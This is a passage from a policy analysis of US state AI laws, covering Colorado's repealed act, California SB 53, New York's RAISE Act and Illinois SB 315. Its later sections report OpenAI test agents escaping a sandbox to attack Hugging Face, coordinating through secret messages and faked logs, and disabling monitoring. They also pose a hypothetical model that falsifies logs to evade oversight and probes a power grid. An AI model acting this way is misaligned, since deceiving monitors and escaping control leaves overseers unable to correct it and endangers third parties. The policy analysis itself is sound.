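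So in this example, supporters have to show that the light law would reduce the chance of a heavier one by more than ten percentage points, not just that a heavier law is likely. If the heavier law cost only three times as much as the light one, the reduction would have to exceed 33 points.

The formula also treats industry as one company, although frontier laws and use-based laws fall mostly on different businesses. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a California rule on automated decisions. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but the total across many ordinary businesses would be large. Suppose frontier developers bear all of *L* but only a fifth of *H*. Cutting the probability of the heavier law from 0.5 to 0.3 then saves them an expected 0.4, less than the 1 they pay for the light law. Google, Meta and OpenAI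 could therefore have accepted every premise of the forestalling argument and had good reason to oppose SB 1047. The businesses that stood to gain from it had little reason to follow a bill about frontier models.

Supporters inferred from share prices that *L* was small. On the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so the veto should have lifted share prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected from it. This is evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have devastated the industry. But a billion-dollar cost is only 0.05% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion, which is too little to detect in one day's trading. Share prices also reflect the net effect, *L* minus (*p* − *q*)*H*.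 They would have moved with the index if investors thought the bill was costly but would save the companies from something equally costly later.

Nobody can observe *p* − *q* directly. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, later events are direct evidence only about *p*, the chance of a heavier law without the bill, and not about *q*, the chance if he had signed it. Even *p* remains uncertain, because the absence of a heavier law is compatible with a probability of 20% or of 60%. Comparing states that have frontier laws with states that don't is of limited use, because California differs from most states in ways that affect both kinds of law, such as its many AI companies, and legislators elsewhere react to what it does.

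### Colorado's heavier law and its repeal

Colorado had already passed a law of the kind Mowshowitz feared. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act in May 2024, four months before the veto, so the veto can't have caused it. The act's rules for "high-risk" systems partly followed the EU's AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists the main burdens of the 2024 act. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which broadly means a system treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Businesses that used the systems had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The act also required companies to report to the Attorney General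 within 90 days. It was gentler in one respect than Mowshowitz had predicted, because he expected use-based laws to demand results outright, whereas Colorado required reasonable care and gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and fixed the violations they found.

Polis worried from the start that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, as he wrote in a letter to legislators quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024). R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* points out that he also used the letter to ask Congress to pre-empt such rules. He later supported a federal moratorium on them.

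The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Polis called legislators back for a special session and asked them to change it. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that after six days they had agreed only to move the start date to 30 June. That autumn he set up a working group to draft a replacement.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to make their systems express the state's views on controversial topics (xAI, 2026). Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case. The Justice Department (2026) relied instead on the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that the act made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

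Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for now. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars him from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, so the parties evidently knew the legislature might pass one.

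Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the reports to the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, to the extent commercially reasonable.

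The new law requires very little of frontier developers. It excludes general-purpose language models if nobody configures or markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid such use (National Law Review, *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*, 2026). Companies remain liable for discrimination under older laws, and the new law voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. When Jones Walker published its guide on 26 October, Weiser had not adopted the final rules, so xAI's 28-day deadline for requesting the injunction had not started to run. The law could therefore take effect in January without anyone to enforce it.

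Colorado's experience weakens the forestalling argument because it suggests that a heavy law may not last. Companies spent money preparing for the 2024 act but never had to comply with it. If a heavy law has only a 40% chance of surviving, and costs nothing when it doesn't, the expected value of *H* in the illustration falls from 10 to 4. Reducing the probability of a heavy law from 0.5 to 0.3 then saves only 0.8, which is less than the light law costs. Counting preparation costs raises that saving somewhat. Colorado may also be unusual, because its governor had wanted the act changed since the day he signed it.

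Lin's prediction was more accurate in Colorado. The law's critics helped rewrite it, and the legislature adopted the working group's framework largely intact. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws and involved more of the affected groups in the second. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". But the rewrite took two years and removed the act's central duty. A safety advocate might reasonably fear that SB 1047 would have been weakened in the same way if Newsom had signed it.

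The lawsuits probably mattered less than their timing suggests. Polis had objected since 2024, and his working group started months before xAI sued. The threat of losing in court may still have contributed to the lopsided votes.

### Other states after the veto

The supporters' prediction seemed right for a few months. In December 2024, less than three months after the veto, a Texas legislator introduced a bill that resembled Colorado's act, according to the National Law Review. A month later, President Trump issued an executive order that made deregulating AI a federal priority. Texas eventually passed a much narrower law, which the National Law Review does not count as a general AI law like the EU's.

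Connecticut is a better example of a use-based law that arrived after the veto. Its CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut employers must now say in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. That requirement costs an employer far less than a yearly impact assessment of every system it uses.

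California also added narrow laws. SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner might. Other laws that took effect the same day require estate agents to disclose digitally altered photographs and bar defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm on its own. SB 1047 probably would not have made any of these laws less likely, since they address complaints unrelated to catastrophes. Newsom signed another law that took effect that day, on the disclosure of training data, before he vetoed SB 1047.

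Counts of bills don't suggest that the veto changed much either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, counted more than 500 AI bills in state legislatures by June 2024, while SB 1047 was still pending. The National Law Review found that state lawmaking on AI sped up between May and August 2026, when California already had a light frontier law in force. If a light law makes states less inclined to legislate on AI in general, the effect was too small to notice. But a count gives a bill on altered photographs the same weight as Colorado's 2024 act, and most bills never pass. The cost of the laws that states enacted would be a much better measure, but it is far harder to calculate.

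The supporters correctly predicted that states would keep regulating AI and that much of the new law would be use-based, but so far they have been wrong about how heavy it would be. Colorado, the first state with a comprehensive AI statute, repealed it before it took effect. Their warning about a crackdown after a disaster remains untested, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 described.

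The clearest mistake in the argument was calling SB 1047 the lightest bill on offer. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which is lighter in almost every respect and closely resembles the separate transparency bill that Ball had suggested. Developers who opposed SB 1047 therefore got a lighter law by waiting, although they could not have known this at the time.

None of this shows what SB 1047 would have done. California went only 15 months without a frontier law, from the veto until SB 53 took effect, and other pressures on the states changed in that time. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed his executive order against state AI laws that December. The order's threats could have made use-based laws lighter whether or not California had a frontier law. A supporter can also argue that SB 53 did in 2026 what SB 1047 would have done earlier, and that California would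 have passed something harsher without SB 53. The lack of a heavy law is what we would expect if supporters had overestimated *p*, but at *p* = 0.5 there would still be no heavy law half the time.

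## California's SB 53, the light law that passed

In his veto message, Newsom asked for a law based on evidence, but the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. The expert group he convened after the veto proposed making the companies share more of it. The guiding idea of the group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was "trust but verify". The report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

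Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. The month after the report came out, he amended it to include the group's findings (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*), and the final act covers all three priorities. One of the bill's sponsors told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the last amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

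The Legislature left out most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. SB 53 doesn't forbid developers from releasing dangerous models, require outside audits or a way to shut models down, or create a board to oversee the industry. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. SB 53 kept the published safety document, the incident reports, the whistleblower protection and the plan for a public computing cluster, though work on the cluster starts only if the Legislature funds it.

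### Who has to do what

SB 53 uses the common threshold of 10^26 training operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that crossed the threshold with billions in investment but no revenue would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. The act drops SB 1047's $100 million cost test and, like SB 1047, sets no territorial limit.

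The duties below come from the act itself, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
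| Risks from using models inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | The same |
| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

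The last row means a smaller frontier developer has duties but faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring them. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue the developer.

A safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The act doesn't set a standard for any of these, so a short and unambitious framework could be lawful. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

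Once a large developer has published its framework, however, it has to follow it. Suppose the framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it breaks the law, even though no law required it to promise the test. It can drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Other companies and journalists would notice, and if the company cares about its reputation, that may deter it more than the penalty would.

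Developers must publish the transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They already publish "system cards", which describe a model and its test results, and a system card that includes the required information counts as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

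### What counts as an incident

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The definition of an incident turned out to be the most important part of the act in its first year. It covers only four kinds of event:

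- access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

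Under the first definition, stealing a copy of the world's most capable model's weights would not be a reportable incident until someone was hurt. This is odd for a law meant to give early warning, since by then the state could do little about the theft.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must pass the usual threshold for deaths, injuries or property damage, which doesn't include a fall in a company's share price. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

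### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

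In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, San Francisco Public Press objects that late amendments excluded thousands of junior staff, freelancers and board members from the protections. An engineer who doesn't work on safety may still overhear that a safety test was faked. The act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and states that other employees can use it to report breaches of SB 53, which softens the exclusion a little. But the general law helps the engineer only if the company has broken a law, and a company can run a serious risk without breaking SB 53.

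Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on how severe the violation is. The maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalties. SB 1047 would have tied the maximum to the model's computing cost. If money were the only consideration, a developer would often do better to pay $1 million than to delay a major release by a month.

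### The clauses about other governments

Several clauses in SB 53 let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does so. The federal document doesn't need to require any report to California.

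If a developer chooses a designated federal standard and falls short of it, the developer violates Californian law. Because the office can designate a guidance document, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable in California against any company that chose it. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a framework and transparency reports.

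The act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The pre-emption clause adds little, because the Supremacy Clause already has that effect. The severability clause matters more in practice, because it would preserve the duty to publish a framework if, for example, a court struck down the whistleblower rules.

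SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It doesn't stop San Francisco, for example, from regulating landlords' use of AI to choose tenants.

The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must align them with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow, and prefer definitions that a company can apply to itself before training starts. The department can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

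### The first year

Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports submitted under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. As of December 2026, there is therefore no official public count of either.

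Developers must post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but the act doesn't make any agency responsible for checking them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August, seven months after the act took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The hearing was about an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. OpenAI had been testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and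 about 700 joined the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definitions based on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and the published accounts mention neither. They also don't describe damage on a catastrophic scale.

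The definition about deception comes much closer to fitting. Investigators from METR, a research nonprofit, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and such a test is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself. One could also argue that a group of agents that escapes and attacks another company shows a higher risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. The office evidently read the definition more narrowly. Its spokesperson said the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

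A later case fits the deception definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The exception for tests may not have applied, since the agents were doing work for the company. One could still dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI and whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because those reports are confidential.

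With a broader definition, the state would probably not have learned of the Hugging Face attack any sooner, since OpenAI announced it within days of finding out. The change could have mattered more for earlier events. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and that agents hijacked a German website the same month, though the hijacking became public only in September. If OpenAI had understood in May what was happening, a 15-day reporting duty covering such events would have required it to tell the state before the July attack. But a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help when a company fails to notice an incident, and SB 53 has no specific rule on how closely developers must monitor models in testing.

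So most of what the public knows came from OpenAI's own account and from what it let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Wiener and Nathan Calvin, who is now at the advocacy group Encode AI, both worked on SB 1047. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the attack, and Calvin says the state could by now have begun to set up mandatory audits. An audit would at least have let somebody look at the safeguards without OpenAI's permission.

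A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is true of the rules on which companies and models the act covers, but much less true of its reporting rules, because the annual review doesn't cover them and the Legislature would have to amend them on its own initiative.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He relied on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring its own internal policies. If those policies appear in OpenAI's published framework, ignoring them would also breach SB 53.

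Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 such events as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but a court order is a bigger threat to OpenAI than a sum like that. SB 53 itself gives the Attorney General only civil penalties.

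The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that he is singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these claims.

Four days before the state sued, advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government health database. The groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties.

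### Pressure to strengthen the act

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. Such monitoring would fill much of the gap the July attack exposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the company once fought the law.

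This is roughly what Herbert Lin had predicted companies would do once they were subject to an imperfect law. It also supports the opponents' fear that a first law makes the next one easier, because OpenAI could propose an amendment instead of a new statute. By early October, Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). SB 53 clearly didn't satisfy the demand for regulation after the attack. But the attack probably did more than the act to bring these measures about, so they are weak evidence of whether a light law encourages heavier ones when there has been no such incident.

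Californian officials also remained interested in a federal law after the state had its own. Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in a letter urging Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Part of Zvi Mowshowitz's worry about SB 1047 had been that a state law would make officials lose that interest.

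### Does it only write down what developers already did?

The Legislature partly conceded this criticism in the act's findings, which state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. According to the paper, enforcement will probably depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

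Supporters reply that a voluntary promise is worth less than a binding one. According to the same findings, not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail. A company under pressure from competitors might quietly abandon a voluntary framework, whereas SB 53 requires it to follow its framework or change it publicly. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's modesty is a strength, because disclosure leaves developers free to experiment and lets the state write rules for risks that have actually appeared.

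Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes a similar case. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. The report accepts that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. (Some of its writers have since joined Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, so they aren't entirely detached observers.)

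The critics have the stronger argument so far. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence, so it should have captured the most discussed AI incident of its first year, and by the state's own account it did not. The act largely wrote the "trust" half of the California Report's principle into law, but the Attorney General had to use general powers outside the act to attempt the "verify" half. The supporters' point about binding promises is still sound, and it would matter a great deal if Bonta proved that OpenAI had broken commitments in its framework.

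### Does it let one state set national policy?

The R Street Institute objects that SB 53 still lets one state set policy for the whole country, a complaint similar to the one it made about Colorado. The law's supporters are fairly open about wanting influence beyond California. In his signing statement, Newsom wrote of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Wiener told a Washington conference in February 2026 that the act would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

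Supporters defend SB 53 by arguing that nobody else was acting. Anthropic, which backed the bill, said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Supporters can also point to the clauses that give way to federal law. The act imposes very little on people outside California. A reader in Ohio can now look up a developer's safety framework, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, gives California officials no way to keep a model from her.

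Bonta's lawsuit complicates this defence. SB 53 doesn't change developers' duties under any other law, so a company that accepted it as the limit of what California would require was mistaken. Bonta could have brought the same claims even if the Legislature had never passed SB 53. If a judge in San Francisco orders OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models, the order will affect users in all fifty states, because OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for California.

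## New York and Illinois follow California

California enacted the first frontier AI law, SB 53, but New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), three months earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after SB 53 had become law, and she and the legislature agreed to rewrite the act to resemble California's. Illinois then copied the rewritten act and added audits.

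### What New York passed and what it kept

The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, regardless of revenue. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation.

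The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, shortly after President Trump's order against state AI laws. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to changes. The amending act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original rules with a near copy of SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). It dropped the distillation rule, the power to seek court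 orders and the ban on risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

New York kept or added a few provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further reporting rules. Large developers must file an ownership statement with this office, update it at least every two years and share the office's running costs. But CSIS notes that the act has no whistleblower protections.

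The rewrite also narrowed the definition of an incident. The original covered theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. The developer had to report such an event if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final act uses SB 53's definitions, which mostly require death or injury.

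The original act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, and under the original definition OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning of it, though it could have argued that the act covered only models operating in New York and that a model still in testing was not. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares California's definitions, which California's officials have already decided the attack didn't meet. New York gained consistency with California but gave up a rule that might have covered the year's most discussed incident.

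### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois passed its law much faster. SB 315 had been idle for a year when its sponsor filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026. By 27 May it had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Copying must have helped, since the bill's provisions "closely mirror" New York's law, according to a statement quoted by WAND, a local television station. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

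Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework, followed it, issued its transparency reports and described its risks honestly. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

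If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, California might learn of it only from a whistleblower, whereas an Illinois auditor can ask for the results. But the auditor checks compliance and does not decide whether the model is safe to release, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standards, as Keith reports. Illinois refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which leaves auditors to define much of this themselves. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, raised the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests help, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

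California had considered the same requirement and dropped it. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors without making frontier developers hire them:

- SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and systems. A state agency oversees the system and sets requirements for their expertise and methods, according to a press release from the California State Senate.
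- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

These laws fit together better than the word "patchwork" suggests. Illinois requires audits, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state has no system for licensing auditors. California is building a system for vetting auditors but does not require developers to hire an auditor. A developer might hire a firm from California's registry for its Illinois audit, provided the firm also meets the Illinois rules.

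### One incident, three reports

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
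| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a large developer find at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model doing internal coding work has falsified its logs to escape monitoring and, while unmonitored, probed a power company's control systems. Nobody is hurt or in immediate danger, but this is a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois because the engineers reasonably believe that the deception has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

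The company must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Its report to California is due by Tuesday 16 March, if it discovered the incident on the Monday. It can't safely wait for its investigation to finish, because the 72 hours start once it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. New York and Illinois let it amend the report later. If lives had been at immediate risk, all three laws would have required it to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, by Tuesday morning.

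Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, so the company can write one report and send it to all three states by Thursday, 12 days before California's deadline. If it missed every deadline, the maximum penalties would total $3 million for first violations, or $7 million if it had broken each law before.

A single process can handle most of the other duties too. The developer can write one framework in the detail New York requires, and publish the summaries in its transparency reports in the machine-readable format Illinois requires. It must file ownership statements in both states, but much of the information is the same. The audit is an extra cost, but only once a year.

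In 2027, a developer can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws by following the strictest version of each rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. That is closer to what a developer will face than the description of New York's act as "another unique state standard" in a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

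That could change without any legislature voting, because New York's office may add reporting requirements. Officials in the three states may also interpret the same definition differently, in which case a cautious developer will report whatever the broadest interpretation covers. The states have different conditions for letting a developer follow a federal standard instead. California and New York require the federal incident-reporting rules to be at least as demanding as their own, and New York also requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires comparable audits as well.

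### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The word "patchwork" describes state AI law in general much better. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law in 40 states. Its data were last updated on 10 July 2025, before California or New York enacted its frontier law, so neither law is among the 131.

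Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI rules. His examples are rules on how AI is used, not frontier laws. One is a California regulation that lets consumers opt out of certain automated functions.

CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is also about state AI law as a whole. The smaller of its two parts is a $39 billion saving on contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It estimates that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, and assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% productivity gain, which CCIA assumes contractors would pass on in full through lower prices.

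The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. It phases in that gain year by year, which adds about $3.2 trillion of output over the decade, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of that added output in tax.

CCIA wrongly credits pre-emption with the whole $3.2 trillion, since Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not of pre-emption. CCIA's figure assumes that AI would add nothing to economic growth for a decade if state laws remained in force. If those laws held back a tenth of the gain, pre-emption would bring in $56 billion in extra tax revenue, and if they held back a hundredth, less than $6 billion. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because other forecasters expect more growth from AI, but a cautious growth forecast doesn't make up for assuming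 that state laws would block all of that growth.

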